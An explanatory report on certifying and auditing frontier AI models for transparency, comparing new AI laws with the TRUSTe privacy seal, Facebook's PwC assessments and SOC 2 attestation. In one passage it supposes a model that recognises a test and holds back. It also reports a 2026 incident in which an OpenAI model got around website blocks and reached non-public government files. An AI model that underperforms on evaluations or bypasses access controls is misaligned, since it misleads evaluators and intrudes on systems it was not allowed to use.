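# Certification and mandatory evaluation of AI models for transparency

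## What certifying an AI model for transparency would mean

Certifying an AI model for transparency would mean that a body independent of the developer formally states that the model or its developer meets a set standard of openness. Companies have long bought certificates of this kind for their privacy practices and computer security. The idea is newer for AI, and most of the relevant law dates from 2025 and 2026.

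That law mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold in Illinois, for example, is 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, so the duties are capability-linked, meaning they apply only once a model reaches a set level of capability or of a proxy for it.

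Certifying a model as "transparent" is difficult because the word can mean that the developer has published the required information (disclosure), that what it published is true (accuracy of claims), or that an examiner can tell from the model's internals or written reasoning why it acts as it does (inspectability). One of these can easily hold without the others. A developer can publish a long report full of errors, or keep accurate records that outsiders never see, and an honest developer may not know why its model acts as it does.

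### Who takes part, and what the examiner produces

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified objective standards, usually by issuing a mark or label. The definition comes from a working group of academics, auditors and technology companies. Certification involves four parties. An examiner, usually a private firm, assesses the developer. An accreditation body decides which firms are fit to be examiners; in Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The fourth party, perhaps a customer, an insurer or a regulator, relies on the result. Several US proposals would have a government license or register the examiners itself. Such examiners are usually called independent verification organisations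 (IVOs).

Certification is done for the people or organizations that rely on the certificate, but they see the least of the process, perhaps only a mark on a web page and none of the working papers behind it. The developer typically hires and pays the examiner, which gives the examiner a reason to be lenient. Accreditation exists partly to counter that incentive.

All of them also need a standard. The working group criticizes early AI management standards for setting out how a company should make and carry out decisions without settling whether those decisions should serve safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments have to settle the aims, because otherwise examiners will not know what to look for and buyers cannot compare certificates. A transparency standard that did not define "transparency" would have the same fault.

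The examiner's work can take several forms, which public debate tends to run together:

- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as putting 500 chemistry questions to it and grading the answers.
- An audit is an outsider's check of a company's conduct or claims against stated criteria, and it ends in a written report. The auditor may never touch the model.
- An attestation starts with a statement by the company's own management, for example that only 40 named employees can copy the model. The auditor then signs an opinion on that statement.
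- A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, for a set scope and a set time.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification. A law that requires "assessment" could therefore require any of them. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for a certificate.

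Audits of AI developers also differ in what they assess. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own rules require, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough. If a developer's rules require one round of safety tests a year, a compliance auditor looks for evidence that the tests were done. Someone assessing adequacy asks whether once a year is often enough for a model that changes every few weeks.

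Certification can be voluntary or compulsory. When a government demands it before release, it amounts to a licence. OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Engine, another commenter, warned of a "regulatory moat" that would protect large companies from start-ups. NTIA concluded that compulsory certification of all AI systems would be impractical, and that any requirement of proof before release has to leave room for newcomers. The Center for Democracy and Technology commented that an audit before release may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. This is a reason to give certificates short expiry dates and to repeat the examination after release.

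### One sentence, certified in three senses

Suppose a developer's report on a new model contains the sentence "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons." This sentence and the numbers that follow are invented.

An examiner can certify disclosure by comparing what the developer has published on its website with what the law requires. If the law requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments, the examiner checks that the developer published one for this version of the model before releasing it. If the law also requires the developer to say whether outside evaluators took part, the examiner checks that the report does so. An examiner could do this in an afternoon without talking to anyone at the company, but it would not test whether the report's claims, such as those about biological weapons, are true.

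Checking that claims are accurate is far more work, since nearly every word needs a precise meaning. The examiner has to establish which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and whether the safety filters were on. The examiner also has to find out what counts as "serious" help, whether the developer chose that threshold before or after seeing the results, and whether "found no" covers every run or leaves out unfavorable ones. This requires the raw records and staff who will answer questions. Ideally, the examiner also gets access to the model and runs the tests again.

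Even complete and honest records may not settle the matter. Say the developer gave 20 volunteers the model and another 20 only a search engine, set both groups a harmless stand-in task, and counted how many succeeded. Six of the 20 with the model succeeded (30%), against four of the 20 without it (20%). The gap is 10 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval for it is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) = 0.10 ± 0.27,

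or roughly from −17 to +37 points. Now let the developer's own rules define "serious help" as a gain of 25 points or more. The sentence in the report is true, in that the tests did not find serious help. But tests this small could not have ruled it out either. At the same success rates, the developer would have needed about 64 people in each group to bring the top of the interval just under 25.

A certification standard would have to specify what checking a sentence for accuracy means. One examiner might certify a sentence about a model's tests because it matches the records, while another might refuse because the tests can't support what readers will take from it. Both could say they had checked its accuracy. Checking whether the tests support what readers will conclude is harder to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations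 that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

Inspectability matters because even large, well-designed tests may not show why a model gave no useful help. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or it may have recognised the test and held back. All three produce the same unhelpful answers, but they have very different consequences. Missing knowledge protects against anyone who uses that version of the model without modifying it. A refusal protects until someone finds a way around it. If the model was holding back, the test results provide little evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

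To tell these apart, the examiner would have to look at the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or read the reasoning it writes out before answering and have grounds to trust that reasoning. Experiments would have to show whether an examiner can do this reliably. Requiring inspectability would also mean that the certificate no longer reflects only the developer's conduct. A developer can improve disclosure and accuracy by trying harder, but inspectability depends partly on the state of the science, so a developer could fail that test without having done anything wrong.

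### Why publication came to seem insufficient

The first US laws aimed at frontier models focus on disclosure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also extends whistleblower protections. A frontier AI framework here is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models.

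New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The original act required a "safety and security protocol" that detailed testing procedures and cybersecurity measures, among other things. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that large developers must instead publish a frontier AI framework, the same document that California requires. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by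 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

Under both laws the developer writes the framework, judges whether it has followed it, and reports on itself. The state attorney general can go to court over violations, but neither law requires an independent audit, as Cooley points out. Earlier proposals in California would have included third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the enacted law is narrower. There is some evidence that companies don't always fully follow the frameworks they publish. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), carried by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, found that 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks in 2025 but that implementation "can be mixed". In Britain, the House of Commons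 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in regulation. An Illinois law will require annual outside audits of large developers, and bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would add outside checks to federal law.

Disclosure still has some value, because a published framework gives auditors some of the criteria they need. Once a developer has committed in writing to run a particular test before each release, an outsider can ask to see the results. But a developer who expects such requests has a reason to promise little.

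Australia's proposal grew out of an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government only months later, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties: keep security controls across development and deployment, manage serious risks, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and follow the standards as they change. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

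As announced, the evaluation duty would give outside evaluators the access they need to check accuracy, but it falls some way short of certification. The government has promised more detail after consultation and has set no date for the bill. *AI in Australia's interests*, an earlier release from the Prime Minister of Australia, gave early 2027 as the expected date for national AI standards to become law, but it dealt mostly with data centres and came out before the government announced the frontier duties.

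Vietnam's AI law comes closer to certification in the strict sense. According to Cooley, high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessment (a check that a product meets set requirements), audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes. Medium- and low-risk systems have lighter duties, such as transparency and incident reporting. These duties depend on a system's risk class, whereas the US state laws apply according to the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act also requires conformity assessment for certain high-risk systems.

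| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None; developers publish frameworks and reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | None; developers publish frameworks and reports |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit of large developers |
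| US federal bills, among them the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Varies by bill |
| European Union, AI Act | Enacted | Conformity assessment for certain high-risk systems |
| Australia, frontier AI duties | Announced 10 November 2026; no date for a bill | Companies must permit independent evaluation of their models |
| Vietnam, AI law | Enacted | Conformity assessment, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems |

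## Privacy certification: the TRUSTe seal and Facebook's ordered assessments

Outside firms vouched for how internet companies handled personal data long before anyone proposed certifying AI developers. Two American schemes left enough of a record to judge how well this worked. In the first, websites voluntarily bought the TRUSTe privacy seal. In the second, a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, required Facebook to have an outside professional examine its privacy program every two years.

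### What the TRUSTe seal certified

TRUSTe started in the late 1990s as a non-profit co-founded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among others. The companies behind it preferred private certification to the threat of FTC regulation. A certified site could show a TRUSTe logo, typically on the page where people registered or paid. The law firm Hunton describes the standards as concerning how transparent a company was about its use of data and what choices it gave people. The seal therefore certified transparency, mostly in the sense of disclosure. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. Rules it added later often repeated what sites already had to do, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails.

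Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, gives examples of how little the seal could mean for a visitor. Maxmoolah.com, which held the seal, promised "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers. A tester who gave the site an email address received 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy had disclosed that it could share addresses. TRUSTe also looked into complaints about another company, Gratis Internet, in 2004 and cleared it. Litigation by New York's attorney general later showed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

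Applicants paid up to $7,999 a year and largely certified their own practices. TRUSTe's website promised an annual recheck. According to another law firm, Winston & Strawn, this was supposed to include looking for material changes to the privacy policy, checking the placement of the seal and verifying compliance with outside rules such as those on children's data. An examiner could do most of that without finding out what the site did with an email address. TRUSTe depended on complaints to learn of actual misconduct. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward. TRUSTe concluded that none required a member to change its practices or justified an on-site audit, and it had revoked two seals in ten years.

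### Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites

To find out whether certified sites behaved better, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Neither visitors nor TRUSTe had this information. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, entered a fresh email address into each form it found, and counted the emails that address received. It used a separate virtual computer to install every program a site offered and scan for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, security exploits and links to bad sites. Edelman matched its verdicts on about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and of BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau.

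| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of web address. It also remained, with weaker statistical support, when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

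BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but three bad sites among 287 is weak evidence. If members were bad at the same rate as uncertified sites, about seven bad sites would be expected, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, however, the estimated association is negative, though not statistically significant. The data therefore show neither a clear adverse effect nor a clear benefit at BBBOnLine.

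TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion of an early version of Edelman's study, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site had to change something before getting it. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a certifier can improve every site it admits and still end up with a group that is worse than average if the applicants start out bad enough.

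A harder objection to answer is that SiteAdvisor also tested for things the seal never promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman grants this, but answers that people treat a seal as a sign of good business practice in general, so the relevant test is whether certified sites are good in the ways people care about. If he is right, an honest certifier can still mislead people when its standard is much narrower than the word on its seal. A seal calling an AI model "transparent" would then carry the same risk, because "transparent" is at least as broad a word as "trust".

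### Why a voluntary seal can attract the less trustworthy

Economists call this pattern adverse selection. When buyers cannot observe quality, the sellers who take up an offer may be disproportionately bad ones. Edelman begins with the condition under which a seal carries good news. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site has the seal". By Bayes' rule, someone who sees the seal should believe the site trustworthy with probability

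P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

This exceeds the starting probability P(t) only if P(s | t) > P(s | not t), meaning that trustworthy sites hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The odds that a site was trustworthy were 39 to 1 overall but only about 17 to 1 for sites with the seal, so a well-informed visitor should have taken the seal as a mild warning.

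An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year. An established bookshop, already known to its customers, would gain only $5,000 from the seal, so it does not apply. An unknown site that makes its money by selling email addresses would gain $20,000, so it applies. If the certifier accepts applicants' descriptions of themselves, this site can get the seal as easily as the bookshop could. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the certifier has little reason to object, since it is paid for each certificate it issues and earns nothing from a refusal.

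Edelman suggests two reasons why TRUSTe survived, although one would expect people to learn to ignore such a seal and sites then to stop buying it. Some people may go on trusting seals. Others may learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in earlier years, so that reputable early members lend credibility to worse ones that join later. If people learn slowly, the average quality of members should fall over time, and TRUSTe's old membership lists fit that prediction. Edelman classed as untrustworthy none of the 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% of the 1,467 in January 2000, and 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table is higher because it covers only members among the popular sites.) However, he had no safety data from the 1990s, so he judged early members by their later behaviour, which would misclassify any site that had changed in the meantime.

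Adverse selection weakens when a certificate is harder for a bad applicant to get than for a good one. If the certifier in the example tested what applicants do with email addresses and refused those who sell them, the address seller would have to give up its business to qualify, so it would not apply. People would then have a reason to trust the seal, and the bookshop might gain more than it pays in fees. BBBOnLine moved partly in this direction by requiring applicants to belong to the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow some three dozen rules. This took time, and a backlog built up. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates in all on its website, and the program later closed to new applicants.

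### The missed rechecks

In November 2014 the FTC announced a complaint against TRUSTe, alleging that it had failed to carry out the promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the reviews due in that period. TRUSTe's chief executive added that 90% of those clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). By TRUSTe's own account, then, some certificates went two years or more without a check while the public believed they were checked every year.

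The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after a public comment period, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs. A certifier could obey these prohibitions and still award its seal to a company that had done little more than publish a privacy policy.

### Facebook's assessments and Cambridge Analytica

When the law requires a company to be assessed, the company can't choose whether to apply, which removes the adverse selection that Edelman described. Facebook came under such a requirement after complaints by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and others. The FTC concluded that Facebook had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The FTC's order, final in 2012, required a "comprehensive privacy program" and 20 years of assessments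 by a qualified and independent professional. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

PwC's first assessment covered the six months to 11 February 2013. In its cover letter to the FTC, Facebook (2013) said that a team of thirteen had worked on site for fifteen weeks and held more than 65 meetings. The assessment was an attestation, so it began with a statement by Facebook's management that the company had a privacy program and that its controls worked. A control is a procedure meant to reduce a risk, such as requiring new employees to complete privacy training within 30 days. PwC tested the controls by asking questions, observing and inspecting records. It then signed an opinion that they were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy, judged by criteria specific to the company. In the opinion, PwC disclaimed any responsibility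 for whether Facebook complied with privacy law. Two years later, Facebook (2015) described the program to the FTC as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

The next two assessments covered February 2013 to February 2015 and February 2015 to February 2017. In that time, about 270,000 Facebook users took a survey through an app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. The app also collected data about their friends, as many as 87 million people in all, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, but the company did not tell the affected users at the time, according to CBS News. The episode became a public scandal in March 2018.

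Both of PwC's assessments were favourable. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that, in the assessment dated April 2017, PwC found that the controls had worked "in all material respects" throughout the two years. CBS News could not tell from the published version whether Facebook had told PwC about the data.

PwC's opinions could have been correct about the controls it assessed. EPIC notes that both reports describe Facebook as requiring outside developers to agree to its terms and data policy. That control could work as described and still not stop a developer from passing data on, as Kogan did in breach of the terms. To find the problem, PwC would have had to examine what developers did with the data, or whether anyone at Facebook was checking.

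PwC had once found a weakness of this kind. In 2013 it tested Facebook's arrangements with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, which had access to user data for their devices, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook monitored whether they followed its data policies. The public learned of this only after Facebook described it in an October 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* notes that the version of the report released by the FTC left the finding out. Facebook called it an exception within a positive assessment. The tests could therefore detect poor oversight of outside companies, but this finding did not change the overall opinion.

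The FTC published the three reports with dozens of pages redacted, and EPIC sued for the rest. *Facebook Files Lawsuit to Stop the Release of Reports About Its Privacy* (Brody, 2019) reports that Facebook moved to join the case and block disclosure. Facebook had argued to the FTC in 2013 that the details would help hackers and competitors. That argument has some merit, since a list of weak controls is useful to an attacker, but the redactions leave readers with a signed opinion and little of the evidence for it.

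PwC's assessments also left out companies that Facebook had bought but that still ran independently. When the FTC asked about this in 2015, PwC sent its explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client", to forward to the agency. PwC said the order required a privacy program only for Facebook itself, and that it did test Facebook's controls where the acquired companies used them. The FTC raised the matter again in 2017, and EPIC says the agency took the answers at face value.

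### How an assessment can rest on management's own assertions

After the FTC's settlements with Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, the director of the agency's consumer protection bureau said that auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains why the assessments did not do this. The orders required an "assessment" that followed generally accepted professional procedures, but did not specify which kind. Facebook and Google chose attestation, a format also common for security controls. Attestation also let the companies' management select the assessment criteria.

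Gray argues that the result can be circular because management asserts that its privacy program is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that it is. She quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it.

She found that Google's assessments came down to seven points, such as having a written privacy program, staff who work on it and a process for assessing risks. An assessor could confirm these by finding a privacy policy on the website and training for some employees. The professional vocabulary makes this sound more demanding than it may be. An "inquiry test", for example, can consist of asking an employee whether a control exists. Another expert she quotes says an assessor might confirm that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while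 an auditor would try to set one.

Gray also writes that the published assessments seem to lack a map of where personal data comes from and where it goes, which she considers the core of a privacy audit. At Facebook, such a map would have had to include the flow of friends' data to app developers. She adds that the public version of Google's first assessment does not mention a violation involving tracking in the Safari browser, which the FTC was pursuing over the same period.

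Gray's analysis warrants some caution because it is a working draft and she read the redacted reports. Some of what she found missing may be in the blanked-out pages, as the finding about phone makers was. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that she had worked for the FTC and then for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. But her main point does not depend on the hidden pages, because PwC states in its published opinion that the opinion rests on management's assertion and company-specific criteria. She does not reject attestation altogether, and writes that with sufficiently detailed criteria it would look much like an audit.

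Compliance audits of frontier AI frameworks could have the same weakness. If a developer promises only to "consider" catastrophic risks before release, an auditor could accurately confirm that it did, and the public could still learn very little.

A weak assessment might also protect the company that bought it. In a 2015 dissent, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Gray wanted the FTC to state plainly that getting an assessment is not a safe harbour. She also proposed that the agency choose and direct the assessors, with the company paying.

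### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called a record penalty, to settle claims that included violating the 2012 order. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. According to Hunton, the settlement now requires the assessor to gather facts independently and not rely primarily on management's assertions, and it prohibits Facebook from misrepresenting anything to the assessor.

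The choice of assessor changed less. JD Supra reports that the company still selects the firm, but the FTC has to approve it. The assessor reports to a committee of independent directors and meets them without management present. The FTC says that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls neither the committee nor the assessor. This arrangement stops short of Gray's proposal. Facebook still pays the assessor, and experiments on auditors suggest that who pays them affects what they report.

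The order also gives the assessor more to examine. Facebook must conduct and document a privacy review before it introduces or changes any product, and the program covers WhatsApp and Instagram. When the company discovers an incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users, it must send its records of the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. If that rule had been in force in December 2015, Facebook would have had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica by the end of January 2016, more than a year before PwC signed its favourable report.

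The first assessment under the new order came in 2021 and covered six months. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, Protti (2021), wrote that the agreement with the FTC had already led to improvements in nearly all of the company's privacy work. The 230-page report was more critical than PwC's opinions had been. It credited Facebook with commitment to rebuilding its program but found "gaps and weaknesses" and substantial shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The new evidence rules may explain part of the difference, but a harsher verdict was likely under any rules because the order also demanded a much larger program, which Facebook was still building. The public version leaves out the full explanation of the gaps, so outsiders don't know what serious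 problems the assessor found.

The disputes continued after the new order. The FTC later proposed further changes to it, alleging among other things that Facebook had broken a promise to stop sharing users' data with apps they had not used for 90days. The FTC said the sharing had continued for some users since April 2018, when the cutoff was introduced, including while the new order was in effect.

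### Certification under EU data protection law

Articles 42 and 43 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation set up a voluntary certificate with more public control than TRUSTe's seal had. National data protection authorities approve the criteria for national certificates, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, approves the criteria for EU-wide seals. Private bodies can issue certificates if they are accredited, and accreditation lasts at most five years. A certificate covers particular data processing operations and lasts at most three years, but it can be renewed. The issuer or the authority must withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the criteria. Certification provides no safe harbour, because it does not reduce a company's legal responsibility or limit the authorities' powers, although the authorities take it into account when deciding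 on a fine. Take-up has been slow. The Board approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022, more than four years after the regulation began to apply.

TRUSTe renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and still sells privacy certifications under the old name. In 2024 it added a TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification, which is also voluntary.

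## Security attestation: how a SOC 2 report is made

PwC's assessments of Facebook were attestations, and companies that handle other firms' data also buy attestations about their computer security. The usual American format is the SOC 2 report, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed as outsourcing and cloud computing grew. An accounting firm examines a company's controls once, and the company shows the result to every customer who asks. According to slides from the University of Waterloo (2025), companies had previously used standards meant for controls over financial reporting, which did not cover the reliability of systems more broadly. Only licensed accounting firms can issue a SOC 2 report, as Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn't a Software Feature* explains.

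### Criteria, scope and assertion

The auditor judges the company's controls against criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others, according to *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained* (Falk, 2023). The criteria cover matters such as how a company restricts access to its systems, detects faults, approves changes and manages suppliers.

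The SOC 2 criteria are very general. Many include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains that in a SOC 2 examination these objectives come from the company's own commitments to customers and its requirements for the system. For example, the availability criteria set no minimum level of performance, so a company that promises to be online 99% of the time can satisfy them as well as one that promises 99.99%. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, which describe what good controls usually look like, but an examination does not have to address each one.

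A SOC 2 examination is still stricter than the privacy assessments Gray criticised, in which Facebook and Google chose the criteria themselves. The accounting profession writes the SOC 2 criteria, and the company writes the controls meant to meet them.

ATPI, a travel management company based in Manchester, has a SOC 2 report on its website. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the company's booking system, for security and availability only, from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. ATPI wrote a description of the system and its controls. The examination left out two suppliers, Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the software company TripStax. The description lists controls that these suppliers should have, such as a review of new code before TripStax puts it into use, but the auditor did not check whether they had them. The description also assumes that customers take certain steps, such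 as reporting compromised accounts immediately.

ATPI's management then made its assertion: the description was accurate, the controls were suitably designed, and they had worked throughout the three months.

### Tests, exceptions and the opinion

The auditor, A-LIGN, tested controls in four ways: asking staff about them, watching staff carry them out, inspecting documents and system settings, and carrying out the controls again itself. Some of these methods give much better evidence than others. For example, to check that only authorised people could restore backups, A-LIGN asked the chief information officer and then inspected the list of users who could do so. The list is stronger evidence because an executive can be mistaken about who has access.

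Some of the tests seem to rest on little evidence. ATPI was supposed to compare forecast demand with capacity "bi-weekly". The only evidence A-LIGN lists is an annual forecast, yet it noted no exception, meaning no case where the control failed to work as described.

A-LIGN found an exception in how ATPI took on new staff. Two of the five new employees it sampled had not acknowledged the staff handbook and code of conduct when they joined. Management replied that a new personnel system would address this, and that all five had accepted a separate acceptable use policy. The reply appears at the end of the report, in a part that A-LIGN did not examine.

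After the tests, the auditor signs one of four kinds of opinion. The terms come from financial auditing, and *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines several of them. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. If it was late once in 25 cases, the auditor would probably list an exception and still sign an unqualified (favourable) opinion. If one office never closed accounts, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, approving everything except that failure. If access controls had broken down across the company, the opinion would be adverse. If the company withheld the records, the auditor could disclaim, meaning decline to give an opinion.

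ATPI got an unqualified opinion. That seems reasonable, since an unsigned handbook is unlikely to expose a customer's data, but a customer who read only the opinion would not learn of the exception. The AICPA also offers a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results. If a frontier developer published only the equivalent of a SOC 3 report, the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement of which exceptions were minor.

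### Type 1, Type 2 and the difference from a certificate

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's description and on the design of its controls as of one date. A Type 2 report, such as ATPI's, also covers whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months, and lists the tests. If a company requires a manager to approve every change to its software, a Type 1 auditor checks that the procedure exists and would work if people followed it. A Type 2 auditor also picks changes from the period and checks whether a manager approved them.

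The difference between the two is large for a frontier AI framework. A developer could get a favourable Type 1 opinion on a plan to test every model for dangerous capabilities before testing any.

Neither type of report is a certificate. A SOC 2 opinion covers a past date or period and has no set term of validity, and the company receives a report whether the opinion is good or bad. arc42's *SOC 2* contrasts this with ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security under which companies do receive certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises companies against calling themselves "SOC 2 certified", because the auditor checks that they do what they say they will do. The AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026) describes a logo that companies can use to show they have received a report from a licensed accountant. The description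 does not mention what the auditor concluded.

### What a clean sample shows

Auditors rarely check every instance of a control that operates thousands of times a year, so they draw a sample. Suppose a control fails 5% of the time and the auditor draws 25 independent cases. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28,

or about 28%. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would need 59 cases. Looked at from the other side, 25 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11% at 95% confidence, because 0.887²⁵ ≈ 0.05. ATPI's sample of five new employees leaves far more uncertainty. With two failures in five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%.

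For handbook signatures this hardly matters. It would matter a lot for a control whose single failure could let a dangerous model out.

Suppose a developer releases twelve models a year and has promised to test each one for dangerous capabilities first, but one year it skips the tests for one model. An auditor who samples five of the twelve releases at random has a 7/12 (58%) chance of missing the untested one. With so few releases, the auditor should check all of them, which removes the sampling error for that year.

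Customers and regulators also want to know about the next release, though, and twelve releases are a small sample to predict from. If the developer's process fails for 5% of releases, there is still a 54% chance of no failures in a year of twelve. That calculation assumes the releases are independent, but the same staff probably run much the same tests on all of them. A faulty set of questions would spoil all twelve results, and the auditor's records would still show twelve completed tests. The releases also differ in importance. Eleven might be minor updates and the twelfth the first model able to give real help with a weapon, so a good average would not be very reassuring.

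Sampling works well for things a developer does often, because an auditor can draw hundreds of cases. Examples include granting employees access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and reviewing conversations that a filter has flagged.

A-LIGN signed its opinion 82 days after the end of the period it covered. A developer releasing a model every month would have released two or three more by then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

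### The allegations against Delve

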